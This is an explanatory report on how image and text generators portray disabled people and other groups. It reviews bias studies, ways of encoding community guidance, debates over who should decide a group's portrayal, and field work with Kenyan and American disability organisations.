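# Asking people how AI should portray them: methods, comparison with expert-written rules, and evidence

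## What it means to specify how a model portrays a group

A request for a generative AI system to write about or draw people rarely states in full how they should look or what they should be doing. The system fills in the rest, partly from patterns in its training data and partly from rules its developer has added. Specifying how a model portrays a group means stating some of these missing details in advance, either as written rules or as examples and scores that serve the same purpose. The *affected group* is the people whom the output describes or depicts, whether or not any of them use the system.

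A request for a photograph of a blind person at work leaves open the person's age and sex, the country, the job, what the eyes look like, whether there is a cane, and whether anyone else is in the room. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) includes a much fuller request, for a middle-aged, totally blind woman who owns a shop. She holds two beauty products while a sighted assistant helps her arrange the shelves, and the goods are tagged and systematically ordered. Each of these details settles something that the short request left to the model. The researchers, from Microsoft, Canva and two American universities, worked with a Kenyan organisation of people with vision impairments. The organisation wanted pictures of blind people in education and careers to counter a common belief in Kenya that schooling them is pointless because there will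 be no work.

### Harm without a lost job or loan

*Representational harm* is the harm a portrayal does to the group it shows, whether by stereotyping, demeaning or omitting its members. Researchers contrast it with *allocative harm*, the loss of something material such as a job, a loan or a medicine. In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) illustrate the difference with an applicant who gets a loan even though an algorithm rates them as a credit risk. The rating, particularly if it is wrong, may still lower the applicant's opinion of themselves, and a count of approved loans would not show that harm. Representational harm can also lead to allocative harm. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) argue that bad portrayals reduce people's chances in education and employment, though they take this from earlier research and did not test it.

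Researchers agree less on what counts as the harm. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) draw on a branch of philosophy that treats utterances as actions. They distinguish what a system does from its effects in the world, and call only the effects harms. Chien and Danks found that eight of the nine types of harm they collected from earlier papers were based on observable behaviour. They would add changes in what people believe and feel, such as stress or a narrower idea of which occupations are open to them. On either view, a blindfold in a picture is a likely cause of harm, not the harm itself. Nearly all the available measurements count features like blindfolds, so they do not measure the effects on people who see them.

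Chien and Danks point out that a negative association can be accurate and useful. Describing less-educated people as less creditworthy may be a fair account of the economy, and hiding this association could leave borrowers with loans and no support. A rule against saying anything negative about a group is therefore a poor specification.

### What models supply when nobody specifies

In the largest recent count, *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) gave 352 prompts, such as "Photo of a disabled Person at a museum", to 17 image generators and collected 119,680 pictures. In every model, the words "disabled" and "mobility impaired" mostly produced wheelchairs. Pictures of blind people leaned towards elderly men and often included blindfolds or sunglasses. Compared with prompts that mentioned no impairment, "blind" produced old white men about seven times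 as often, and "mobility impaired" produced old white women nearly twenty times as often. Software captioned the pictures and guessed each person's age, sex and race. No disabled person rated the pictures, so the figures show a skew but not how much disabled viewers would mind it. An earlier and much smaller study suggests that they would. In *They only care to show us the wheelchair*, Mack, Qadri and colleagues (2024) ran eight focus groups with 25 disabled people, who worried about the same few archetypes.

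Longer prompts do not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues used 400 prompts for each of two groups, people who are blind or have low vision and people with dwarfism. Members of the groups had written the prompts to describe how they wished to appear. Three generators (GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 Ultra and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo) produced 1,200 pictures per group, and five disability specialists checked them against six listed harms for each group. The harms included mechanical-looking eyes and misused canes for blind people, and adults with dwarfism drawn as children or fantasy characters. At least one listed harm appeared in 32.2% of the pictures of blind people and 37.5% of the pictures of people with dwarfism. Two standard safety filters had passed all of these pictures. The percentage for blind people is less reliable because the specialists agreed less about what counted as a harm,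 and a single specialist labelled each picture after a trial on 100 images. In that trial, their agreement was 0.65 for blindness and 0.97 for dwarfism, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Generated text can also misrepresent a group by being too positive. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, had three language models write 1,080 social media posts as a person with a disability, and compared them with about 1,250 Reddit posts by disabled people. More than 96% of each model's posts scored as positive in tone, while 53% of the real posts scored as negative. Words such as "grateful" and "inspire" distinguished the models' posts, while "pain", "doctor" and "job" distinguished the human ones. The models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral) were old by 2026, and the comparison is a little unfair because the prompts asked for self-introductions,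 while people often go to a forum because something is wrong. But this difference hardly explains why GPT-4o-mini's posts showed no sign of depression even when the prompt asked for a person with depression.

Stories written by models have a different fault. Researchers at Special Olympics International and Oregon State University asked five popular models for stories about people with and without intellectual disabilities. According to Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate* (2026), the models consistently portrayed the disabled characters as dependent, childlike and in need of supervision. Telling a model to be more positive might improve these stories, but it would probably make the social media posts worse.

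Developers already intervene in how their models portray groups, with mixed results. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion XL, which has few such safeguards, with DALL·E 3, whose developer filtered the training data, blocked certain terms and had ChatGPT refine users' prompts. In 800 images, DALL·E 3 was somewhat less likely to depict "a person with a disability" as someone with a mobility impairment. For pictures of people with mental disorders, an automated measure of mood rated Stable Diffusion XL as more negative, but three human evaluators picked DALL·E 3 as more negative in 66 of 93 choices. The evaluators came from a general online pool and were not screened for disability.

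Developers also can't count on users to ask for something better. In an experiment with 103 people, *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack et al., 2026) found that on-screen help made stereotypes easier to spot, but some participants kept them because they wanted the person in the picture to "look" disabled.

### Forms of guidance

The simplest form of specification is an *instruction*. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) added a short description of a guide cane to an image prompt, explaining that it is collapsible, light and made of aluminium. A blind member of the research team wrote the description. A *constitution* is a longer list of plain-language principles that developers use to train or steer a language model. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for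 scoring an output, which researchers often derive from people's comments on particular examples. *Annotated examples* are pictures or texts with notes on what matters in them. *Ratings* are scores given without reasons.

Ratings seem the least informative of these, but they can capture judgements that people struggle to put into rules. The community leads who took part in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* could not consistently say whether it was worse to draw a disabled adult as an infant or to leave out the disability. They also had trouble separating bad portrayal from bad drawing, so each lead gave every image one overall rating from 1 to 5. The Kenyan lead would give a high rating to a picture of a blind pupil with hands properly on a device, in a mixed Kenyan classroom, even if the model had drawn the Braille machine imperfectly. The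 same picture could fail under the written guidelines of Xu and colleagues, in which a misrepresented Braille device is one of six harms and any one harm is enough to fail an image.

### Routes into a model

Guidance has to reach the model somehow, and there are four main routes.

A *system prompt* is text that a developer or operator places ahead of every user's request. It takes effect at once, and anyone with access can edit it in a minute. But it can only draw on what the model has already learned. An image generator trained on few pictures of guide canes may still render them badly, even if the prompt describes them well.

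*Retrieval* means looking up stored text and giving it to the model along with the request. This allows detailed guidance on many groups, since only the relevant part is fetched each time. It has the same limit as the system prompt, and it has no effect when the lookup fails to find the relevant text.

*Fine-tuning* is further training on selected examples or preferences. Because it changes the model itself, it can teach distinctions that a written description fails to convey, but each revision of the guidance may require more training.

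An *automated judge* is a model that scores another model's outputs, usually with a rubric. Developers can use the scores to train the other model or to filter its outputs. Filtering doesn't change the model, so it doesn't help when every candidate picture is bad.

Xu and colleagues compared several ways of giving one set of guidelines to a judge model that flags harmful pictures. The table gives each method's best F1 score across models. F1 combines the share of flagged pictures that were harmful with the share of harmful pictures that the judge flagged, and ranges from 0 to 1.

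| How the judge received the guidance | Blind or low vision | Dwarfism |
|---|---|---|
| None (random labels) | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Written guidelines in the prompt | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Label copied from the most similar annotated picture | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Guidelines plus a few worked examples in the prompt | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Guidelines turned into yes/no questions | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning of small models on 90 or 40 examples | 0.48 | 0.59 |

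Written guidelines alone did very little. Six of the ten general-purpose models, including GPT-5, scored close to zero with them, and the 0.57 came from a small model whose verdicts often did not match its stated reasons. Turning the same guidelines into separate questions helped far more, at least for dwarfism. For that group, copying a label from the nearest annotated picture, without reading the guidelines, beat most of the alternatives. No method came near the roughly 0.9 that filters reach on ordinary harmful content.

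The fine-tuned judges also adapted poorly when the guidelines changed. Xu and colleagues found that removing one harm from the guidelines after training shifted the scores for the other harms by 16 to 23% on average, depending on the model, and adding a harm shifted them by 18 to 29%. A group that changed its guidelines would probably have to pay to retrain the judges.

All of this concerns judges, and the routes may rank differently for generators. The evidence on using judges as filters is clearer. In the Community Scorers study, an untrained judge let through 95 to 100% of the pictures that community leads had rated badly. A judge trained on the leads' ratings let through 20 to 50% of those pictures and kept 69 to 90% of the good ones.

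### Who writes the guidance, and how much they decide

Guidance on how a model should portray a group can come from the group itself, the general public, experts, or another language model. The public usually contributes by voting on principles, and most of the voters may have no connection with the group. Experts include developers, researchers and other professionals. People disagree about which of them should make the final decision.

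Real projects mix these approaches. In Xu and colleagues' work, specialists in disability research identified recurring faults and turned them into guidelines, which two advocacy organisations then checked and refined. The specialists also did the labelling, to spare disabled people from looking at hundreds of offensive images of themselves. GPT-4o wrote the explanations attached to the training examples, and models in the GPT family wrote their own yes/no questions from the guidelines. The result is mainly an expert-written specification with community approval, though "community-specific" is a fair name for it.

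The amount of control that participants have is a separate matter from who they are. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, set out four levels:

- *Consult*: people state preferences, for example by ranking options.
- *Include*: they deliberate about options that someone else has defined.
- *Collaborate*: they help to create the options.
- *Own*: they shape the procedure as well as deciding the outcome.

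Judging finished pictures for a developer is consultation, while drafting the criteria for portrayal is closer to collaboration. The Kenyan project falls somewhere in the upper middle of the scale. Its lead first spent three months deciding what made a picture good, beginning with a workshop of 16 people with vision impairments and then consulting more than 50 community members. However, the researchers chose the image generators and the filter's threshold, and they removed the most offensive images before the lead saw any.

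Most projects give participants less influence than this. Delgado and colleagues coded 80 research articles that reported participatory methods in AI design and interviewed 12 of the researchers who wrote them. Sixty-eight of the projects gathered preferences or values through surveys, interviews, role-play and similar methods, and 57 of those did so only once. In 74 projects, the leaders picked most of the participants. All 80 gave participants some say over the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model itself, such as its features or decision thresholds. None let them conclude that AI was the wrong tool. The review covers all kinds of AI, including social robots, and predates most work on generated images, so it doesn't show how common these practices are in projects about portrayal.

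Most of the interviewees wanted to do more. They blamed short timelines, uncertain funding and management targets. One described talking to "a bunch of people" and calling it human-centred design. Some projects used proxies, some of them algorithmic, for the people concerned. The posts that Bombieri and colleagues collected are a reason to distrust algorithmic proxies for disabled people, because models posing as disabled people left out most of the trouble with money, work and doctors that disabled people wrote about themselves.

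## Arguments about who should decide how a group is portrayed

Suppose a developer could get equally good pictures of blind people from a panel of disability specialists and from an organisation of blind people. Some writers would choose the cheaper option, while others would still want the organisation to have the final say. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, separate instrumental reasons for involving people, which depend on it producing a better system, from intrinsic ones, which depend on people's right to a say in what affects them. An experiment showing that the pictures came out no better can undermine an instrumental reason but can't refute an intrinsic one. Experiments can still show what a developer gives up by acting on an intrinsic reason. Argument alone can establish who has a claim to decide and how far that claim reaches, but not whose guidance would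 produce the fairer picture.

### What members of a group know

People who live with a disability or within a culture notice mistakes that others miss. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) says so-called non-experts have two kinds of knowledge, one from living with a technology and the other from living with the problem it should solve. A blind person who uses a screen reader may have both. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) describe a similar argument, that affected communities should be involved because they know a lot about how a system is likely to work in practice and because designers tend to underestimate its effects without them.

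This argument is empirical, and it would fail if specialists who had never met a blind person spotted the same errors. It also supports only asking the group, not letting the group decide. A researcher who has interviewed fifty blind people may know more about blindness in general than any one of them does. Someone blind from birth in Nairobi has no special insight into losing one's sight at seventy in Oslo. Part of the harm also lies in how sighted viewers react to a portrayal, which a blind person knows only through how sighted people treat them.

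The best reply is that specialists lose some of what a group's members know when they pass it on. Chasalow and Levy cite work by the design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock on how designers who stand in for a community risk building in false assumptions about what its members want. An interviewer also learns only what she thought to ask. This is a good reason to keep members involved from start to finish, but they could be involved as advisers.

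### Choosing among accurate portrayals

Some blind people are shopkeepers and some are beggars, so facts can't determine which an AI should portray when a user asks only for "a blind person". Under the self-determination argument, blind people should make that choice because they have to live with the result.

Chasalow and Levy retell an episode in which accurate figures did not settle how a group should be treated. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers for two-thirds of the benefit, and defended this with census figures on death rates. From 1884, activists won laws against discrimination in several northern states. They made the factual argument that death rates could change now that slavery had ended. They also argued that equal treatment was a right whatever the death rates were, a claim that better census data could not have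 settled.

The hardest objection is that self-determination belongs to individuals. A woman's say over how she is portrayed does not pass to an organisation she never joined. But a picture of "a blind person" shows nobody in particular, so no individual's consent can settle how it should look. If members of the group don't set the default, it will come from a developer's choice or from whatever happens to be in the training data. A user who wants a portrait of herself can still ask for something else, and the self-determination argument supports her. The argument therefore justifies a group's authority over defaults, but much less authority over what individuals request.

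Viewers also have an interest in how a group is portrayed, because they learn about the world from pictures and stories. A group could choose portrayals that are each accurate but together are as one-sided as the cheerful posts that Bombieri and colleagues collected from language models.

### A fair way to decide

People who can't agree on the right portrayal may still agree on a fair way to choose one, and those who don't get their choice then have some reason to accept the result. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) applies this idea to language models. It proposes that citizens help write and interpret a model's constitution, so that its authority comes from a process they share.

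These citizens are the general public, and most of them don't belong to any given minority. They could hold a fair vote and still leave a small group with a portrayal that its members dislike. The procedural argument and the self-determination argument would then conflict, and a developer would have to decide which takes priority.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that participation is worthwhile. As Maas and Moreno Inglés reconstruct his argument in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), participation takes time and money and may lead to worse-informed decisions, so it needs a justification. Coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives, or their involvement in a scheme of cooperation could each justify it. Himmelreich thinks AI adds none of these to the institutions that use it. Courts, for example, coerce people with or without software. Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that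 people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI in medicine, finance and the courts, and that this is coercion in a broader sense.

That stretches the word. A better answer is that people can't opt out of being portrayed. A blind man who has never used an image generator is still portrayed in its pictures of blind people. Since nobody forces him to do anything, the case for giving him a say depends on whether the pictures have pervasive effects on his life. That is an empirical question, and the existing counts of wheelchairs and blindfolds don't settle it.

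*Power to the People?* (2022) warns against confusing participation with democratic governance, because some matters of public concern need stronger validation than participation can give. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks and that people still disagree about what the phrase means.

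### The case for experts

An organisation can know what it wants and still write guidance that has no effect. The judge models that Xu and colleagues tested did much better on pictures of people with dwarfism when yes/no questions replaced the prose guidelines. Nobody could have learned this from having dwarfism. Knowing how models respond to wording is a skill that developers can test for, and it need not remain a human skill, since models wrote the yes/no questions.

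The number of groups also makes consultation difficult. The Kenyan organisation needed three months for one group in one country. At that rate, a developer would need fifty years to consult 200 groups one after another. It could run the projects at the same time, but people belong to more than one group (blind Kenyans may also be women, Muslims or farmers), and 200 groups form 19,900 pairs. Himmelreich argues that broad participation uses so many resources that it creates injustices of its own. In portrayal, the likely injustice is that groups with paid staff would get careful treatment and the rest would get whatever the model happened to produce. A small expert team can at least draft rules for every group.

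*The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns AI in public spaces, answers the complaint about cost by pointing out that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure. It argues that they could spend on consultation about AI in proportion to the risk, and should weigh that expense against the cost of a harmful system. This argument is convincing for a city with a dozen systems, but less so for a model that can depict anyone.

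Experts can also compare the rules for different groups and notice where they conflict. One organisation may want a disability to be clearly visible in every picture, while another wants it to be incidental, and a user will eventually ask for both people in one scene. Rules can be too consistent, however. A rule that every group should be shown at work would suit the Kenyan organisation but make little sense for pensioners.

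Accountability may be the strongest point in the experts' favour. A court or regulator can demand an explanation from a company or public agency that wrote a bad rule. Sixteen people who attended a workshop can't answer for a model used by millions, and it would be unfair to expect them to. Himmelreich would make administrative and executive bodies more democratic instead of involving more people in more decisions. But the accountability argument only favours experts who have to answer to someone, and it overstates how far AI companies do. According to *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024), developers don't share control partly because large technology firms have insisted they are not liable for what individuals do with their products.

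Some of these experts might work for the group without belonging to it. Chasalow and Levy point out that protecting people against discrimination often takes specialised legal knowledge, which a panel resembling the community may lack. They compare such advocates to the volunteers who once reported on American harvests, whom the government valued for their knowledge of farming rather than for being typical farmers.

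The best reply to these arguments is to divide the work between residents and specialists. *The urban right to AI* proposes giving residents power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and leaving technical parameters to specialists within those limits. For portrayal, the group would decide what is unacceptable and experts would make the model comply.

But the two jobs are hard to separate. The seemingly technical choice between a list of harms, as in Xu and colleagues' work, and an overall rating, as in Kenya, changes which pictures people see. To have real control, a group would have to check the experts' version of its guidance as well as the original.

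### The objection from recognition

In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) reject the assumption that a good portrayal of the group exists. Both sides so far share that assumption and disagree about who can identify the portrayal. Engelmann and Susser draw on political theorists who treat *recognition*, meaning equal social standing, as a part of justice separate from the distribution of money and goods. Their standard is the philosopher Nancy Fraser's *parity of participation*, which requires society to allow all its adult members to deal with one another as peers. By this standard, a portrayal is unjust if it helps to lower one group's standing, even if it is accurate.

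Engelmann and Susser take an example from Safiya Noble's research on image search. Searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women, which roughly matched the American workforce at the time. The results arguably still reinforced the idea that women belong in the lower-status job. A statistician or a representative panel of nurses could confirm that the pictures were accurate, but that wouldn't address this problem. Engelmann and Susser think there are reasonable arguments for and against showing inaccurate pictures, including the harm to users' trust, and that people should decide together.

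Fraser's standard also limits what a group can demand. A claim must address a real loss of standing, and granting it must not subordinate anyone else, inside or outside the group. A religious minority could not use the standard to win recognition for practices that keep its own women unequal. This seriously restricts the self-determination argument, because even a group's sincere and unanimous preference may not be enough to justify its demand.

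Members of a group rarely all agree, so someone has to decide whose preferences count. Engelmann and Susser note that the institution running a participatory project may keep control of who takes part, what they discuss and whether their input changes the model. Chasalow and Levy add that "representative" is ambiguous even when everyone means well. It can mean a variety of views, views in proportion to the population, or extra weight for people whom others usually ignore. They cite a 1929 study in which the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd presented Muncie, Indiana, as a town "as representative as possible of contemporary American life" but left its growing Black population out of their results.

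Some communities reject the idea of representatives. *Queer In AI* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) describes a volunteer organisation of about 870 queer researchers and students in more than 47 countries. The organisation had a president and officers for its first two years but gave them up, partly because its organisers considered it "reductive and impossible" for a few people to represent the whole community. Most of its planning now happens in open chat channels where any member can take part. That seems to work for running events and aid programmes, but before a developer can train a model on an open-ended conversation, somebody has to decide what it concluded.

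Developers usually decide by averaging. In training from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and the developer combines their judgements into a single score for the model to maximise. Suppose half of a group rates pictures with a white cane in hand at 9 out of 10 and pictures with no cane at 1, while the other half does the reverse. Everyone gives 6 to a cane folded in a bag. The average is 5 for a cane in hand, 5 for no cane and 6 for a folded cane, so the model learns to draw folded canes, which were nobody's first choice. Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026), in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, call the general problem *preference collapse*. The folded cane might be a decent compromise, but no one proposed it or agreed to it.

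Image generators can handle disagreement within a group fairly well, because they can draw canes in some images and leave them out of others. Someone still has to choose the proportions, as Engelmann and Susser would point out, and averaging, weighting and separating opinions each produce a different account of the group. But a mixture at least includes the picture the minority prefers. Text is harder, because a model that writes one sentence about a person has to choose one term for them.

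Zent and colleagues suggest working with online communities that already have written rules and ways of settling disputes. In their invented example, members of a mental health forum disagree about which topics are harmful, but they agree to put warnings on posts about past struggles and to remove posts that encourage harm now. A survey that averaged their opinions would probably have missed this agreement. However, this approach gives no say to people who don't take part in such communities, and Zent and colleagues accept that some community rules weren't made democratically.

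Research can measure how much the members of a group disagree and test whether accurate pictures lower anyone's standing, but it can't settle whether equal standing is the right standard. Engelmann and Susser make a good case that no participatory method can establish that a portrayal is just. Their case against using participation to choose a portrayal is weaker, though they don't really try to make it, since they value participation for exposing choices that developers would otherwise make out of sight. Their remedy is public debate, which gives developers little help with the default they have to set in the meantime.

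### Whether participants gain anything

Even a group with clear boundaries and an agreed view might get a bad deal from taking part. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, imagine Thuy, a Vietnamese activist who labels photographs of cultural artefacts for a technology company. The company pays her once, uses her work to improve its image generator, and then puts the generator behind a paywall. Thuy's community has to pay for an improvement that she helped make, and some community members lack a reliable internet connection or can't use the interface.

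Thuy might still benefit if advertisers and publishers used the generator to show Vietnamese people more accurately. Dalal and colleagues doubt that this would change much by itself, citing research on film and television in which visibility did not improve people's material conditions. More accurate pictures could also do harm. A textbook publisher that can generate convincing Vietnamese scenes may stop paying Vietnamese consultants, and fraudsters can use realistic images to impersonate people.

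Thuy is fictional, though Dalal and colleagues based her story on their experience as researchers. Someone could check each step of the story empirically, for instance by counting a publisher's consultants before and after it adopts a generator. The story also leaves out people who gain without taking part, such as a Vietnamese child who finds a familiar kitchen in a schoolbook. Their gain doesn't excuse underpaying Thuy, but it means that a project can exploit its participants and still improve how their group appears.

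Dalal and colleagues say they don't oppose participation, and list ways to improve its terms. Participants could receive royalties for as long as a company uses their data. They could also keep ownership, as in the case of Te Hiku Media, a Māori non-profit that built its own speech transcription models and shares data only with organisations that agree to respect Māori values and pass benefits back to Māori people. Or participants could refuse, like the queer scholars who found that voice-cloning tools copied gay speakers' voices poorly but decided against improving them, because better tools would also make it easier to mock or surveil gay people.

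Ovalle and colleagues question whether marginalised people should design anything with companies that put profit before those people's safety. But if a group that wants better portrayals refuses to take part, the company will probably go ahead with expert-written rules or none, and it will still depict the group. Refusing works best when the company needs something that only the group can supply, such as recordings of a language with few speakers. It is less effective when the company wants rules for drawing wheelchairs, because it can easily ask someone else.

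### One setting at a time

Many of these difficulties get worse when one set of guidance has to serve every use of a model. Suresh and colleagues reviewed attempts to give outsiders a say in general-purpose models, including ratings for training, public votes on principles, and *red teaming*, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Most of these attempts remained at the two lowest of the four levels of participation. Suresh and colleagues call this limit the *participatory ceiling* and say it exists partly because a few companies control the models and have little incentive to share decisions.

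The other cause would remain even if a charity owned the model. A general-purpose model needs guidance that applies to all its uses, but people know most about particular places and tasks. Suresh and colleagues give the example of a teacher who is asked whether "being respectful" or "conveying clear intentions" matters more for a language model. She could give much more useful guidance on a tutoring program in her own classroom.

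They propose building two layers on top of the general model, or *foundation*. The *subfloor* holds shared data, tests and rules for one field, such as health care, and is preferably controlled by charities, unions or local governments. The *surface* is a particular tool used in a particular place. In one of their examples, patients' organisations pool recordings of different accents and dialects to improve and audit a model that transcribes medical appointments. Each hospital's patients and staff then decide whether they want the tool. For portrayal, disability organisations might agree on standards for schoolbook illustrations, and a Kenyan publisher could adapt them with Kenyan readers. This would also reduce the experts' problem with coverage, because publishers would not each have to start from scratch.

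In *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) reached a similar view by studying a programme in which OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to design procedures for public participation. After interviewing some of the teams, they concluded that the programme rested on several assumptions, including that participation must work at large scale, concern a single model and produce abstract principles that people agree on. They would encourage other forms of participation, perhaps without technology companies in charge.

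The examples in Suresh and colleagues are hypothetical, though they discussed each with a specialist in the field. They admit that nobody has settled who is responsible for a harm that passes from one layer to another, and that a subfloor with a very wide remit could concentrate power again. Another difficulty is that much portrayal belongs to no particular field. Someone who asks a general chatbot for a picture of a blind person at work may be making a school poster, a joke or an advertisement, so the model needs a default. Suresh and colleagues would keep some participation at the foundation, which could help set such defaults, but they say it is not enough on its own.

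A researcher could test their central claim by randomly assigning members of one group to write either general principles or rules for a particular schoolbook, then asking other members to judge the resulting illustrations. Suresh and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people reacted differently to AI in realistic tasks than in abstract substitutes. Those experiments suggest that the setting affects people's judgements, but they don't show whether guidance from a concrete setting produces better portrayals.

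## Field studies with community organisations that define a good portrayal through images

People have to be more specific when they choose photographs than when they write principles, because a photograph shows a particular person in a particular place. In *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) spent three months helping three organisations use photographs to define good portrayals. Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa is the Kenyan organisation whose picture of a blind shop owner opened this report. The Short Stature Society of Kenya and Little People of America both represent people with dwarfism, which allows a comparison between two countries.

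The researchers all worked at Microsoft. They chose blindness and dwarfism because two disability experts had reviewed images from 662 prompts, covering ten types of disability, in an internal review and found more defects for these two disabilities. The two also pose different problems for an image generator, because dwarfism is visible in the body, while viewers often recognise a blind person only from something else in the picture, such as a cane.

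Microsoft paid each organisation under a contract, and each organisation supplied a project lead who worked on the study three days a week, for roughly forty days in total. The Short Stature Society's lead had helped to found the society. The American lead was an administrative manager who had been in her organisation for a year and a half.

### Why the researchers began with photographs

The researchers first tried a simpler method on colleagues, asking them to describe a good portrayal in words. The colleagues found this hard and gave abstract answers. It was unclear what they meant by words like "independence" and "diversity", or what either would look like in a picture. This is only weak evidence that the organisations would have had the same trouble, since these early trials involved only research colleagues and no organisation in the study started from written descriptions.

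The leads worked through a series of tasks in a prototype program called the Community Library Creator. Only the first task existed when the study began, and the researchers built the rest week by week in response to what the leads did.

In the first task, a *Photo Pinboard*, each lead chose at least ten pictures and explained why they had selected each one, what made it a good representation, and what it should help other people understand. The blind trust's lead chose a picture of two girls in school uniform using digital Braille devices, with bulky Braille books on the shelves behind them. He said it challenged the belief that education is wasted on girls and on blind pupils. The Short Stature Society's lead chose a picture of three footballers mid-game, because people associate football with height and speed.

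All three leads explained their choices by arguing against stereotypes, though the questions hadn't mentioned them. Whether a picture counts as good therefore depends partly on what its viewers already believe. For example, the picture of the schoolgirls counters a prejudice in Kenya that might puzzle a viewer in Norway.

In the *Magazine*, which came next, each lead chose a cover picture, plus one main picture and three supporting ones for each of five feature pages. This made them set priorities and think about how outsiders would read the pictures. The American lead had a photograph of entertainers with dwarfism on a stage. She re-cropped it to include the audience, who were also members of the community, so that it showed people enjoying themselves together and looked less like exploitation.

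All three organisations chose work as a theme, but they wanted it shown differently. The American lead wanted people doing ordinary jobs, including working from home. The Short Stature Society wanted leaders, such as a politician, as well as bartenders and tea pickers. The blind trust wanted to show that many kinds of job were open to blind people, and chose a DJ and a photographer. If the researchers had asked only for principles, all three organisations might have given the same one, that images should show them at work.

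After consulting their members, the leads each assembled a *Community Library* of about 400 photographs, using donations, archives and new pictures. For every photograph, they wrote down why it was a good portrayal and drew labelled boxes around the important parts. At first they weren't sure what to label for an AI system and included things like a wall clock. The researchers then limited them to five boxes per picture, for people, animals and objects that mattered to the community. Some inconsistencies remained, such as a footstool that was labelled in some pictures but not in others, and a folded white cane that was labelled only as a white cane.

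### From a photograph to a rating

The blind trust's lead wrote that the picture of the shop owner highlighted independence, creativity and entrepreneurship. He explained that she and a sighted assistant arranged the products systematically, which helped her remember her stock and manage it with little support. GPT-4o used the photograph and his explanation to draft a prompt, which he could edit. The prompt described the scene as "showcasing her entrepreneurship and effective organizational skills".

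The follow-up study, *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, includes the final prompt given to the image generators. The researchers had added the labels from the boxes and the words "The scene is in Kenya". The prompt still specified orderly shelves but no longer included the explanation that the order helped her remember where things were.

Neither study gives the lead's rating of the resulting picture. But Thieme and colleagues do report that the Short Stature Society's lead gave a "bad" rating to a generated picture of a student on a stepping stool in a classroom. She liked the blackboard, but thought the student looked like a child in uniform among students of average height. She also thought the stool was unsafe. The kind she knew folded up and had a second step, whereas someone could easily fall off this one.

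The guidelines of Xu and colleagues probably don't cover the problem with the stool, because none of their six harms for dwarfism concerns equipment. The example shows that a short list of harms can leave out problems like this one. It doesn't prove that only members of the group could have noticed the problem, since a specialist in adapted furniture might have noticed it too.

Each lead rated about 300 pictures in this way, from 100 prompts and three image generators. They gave lower ratings for wrong bodies and devices, unconvincing clothes and a poor match with the prompt. A picture of a prizewinner with a trophy got "good" instead of "very good" because the person's T-shirt looked too casual for a competition. Comments were optional, so a developer might see only the rating and not know whether to change the person, the equipment or the shirt.

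The prompts are very upbeat. The Community Scorers study prints thirty samples from the three libraries, and seven of them describe someone as confident or as doing something confidently, including a woman posing in a park. The tone is uncomfortably close to that of the cheerful posts that Bombieri and colleagues collected from language models. GPT-4o may be partly responsible, but the question may be too, since asking why a picture is good invites an uplifting answer.

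### Disagreements about what to show

The American lead resisted some of this optimism. One of her pictures led to a discussion of "separation staring", her term for the way people of average height gawk at people with dwarfism. The researchers asked whether AI could instead show a future in which people with dwarfism were more integrated. She was open to that, but said she would feel "validated" if some pictures still included the staring. She said her community took a certain pride in its history and that things were not yet perfect.

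At a workshop in Nairobi, members of the blind trust disagreed about whether images should show blind people in rural areas. Some worried that such images would reinforce stereotypes, but they also recognised that leaving rural blind people out would marginalise them. Everyone at the workshop lived in the city, so the lead proposed consulting rural members and holding another workshop if the disagreement continued.

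When he visited rural areas, he found many blind farmers. He said he had assumed that visually impaired people didn't farm. In the ninth week he reported adding farming as a sub-theme, and the finished library had 13 pictures of it. Thieme and colleagues don't say whether the urban members came to accept rural portrayals.

The example of the farmers complicates the argument that a group should be consulted because of what its members know. The lead had worked for the organisation for three years and had just spent a day with 16 people with vision impairments, yet he still held a false belief about how blind Kenyans earn a living. Some blind Kenyans knew better, but they weren't among those 16. He learned about the farmers because he had to travel to get photographs for the project. A survey of the organisation's urban members could easily have produced guidance that left farmers out.

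The two dwarfism organisations differed even in what they called their members. The Kenyan lead preferred "people of short stature" and the American lead preferred "people with dwarfism", and each used her own term in her library. The American lead called having this kind of say "life changing", because disabled people were used to others deciding for them.

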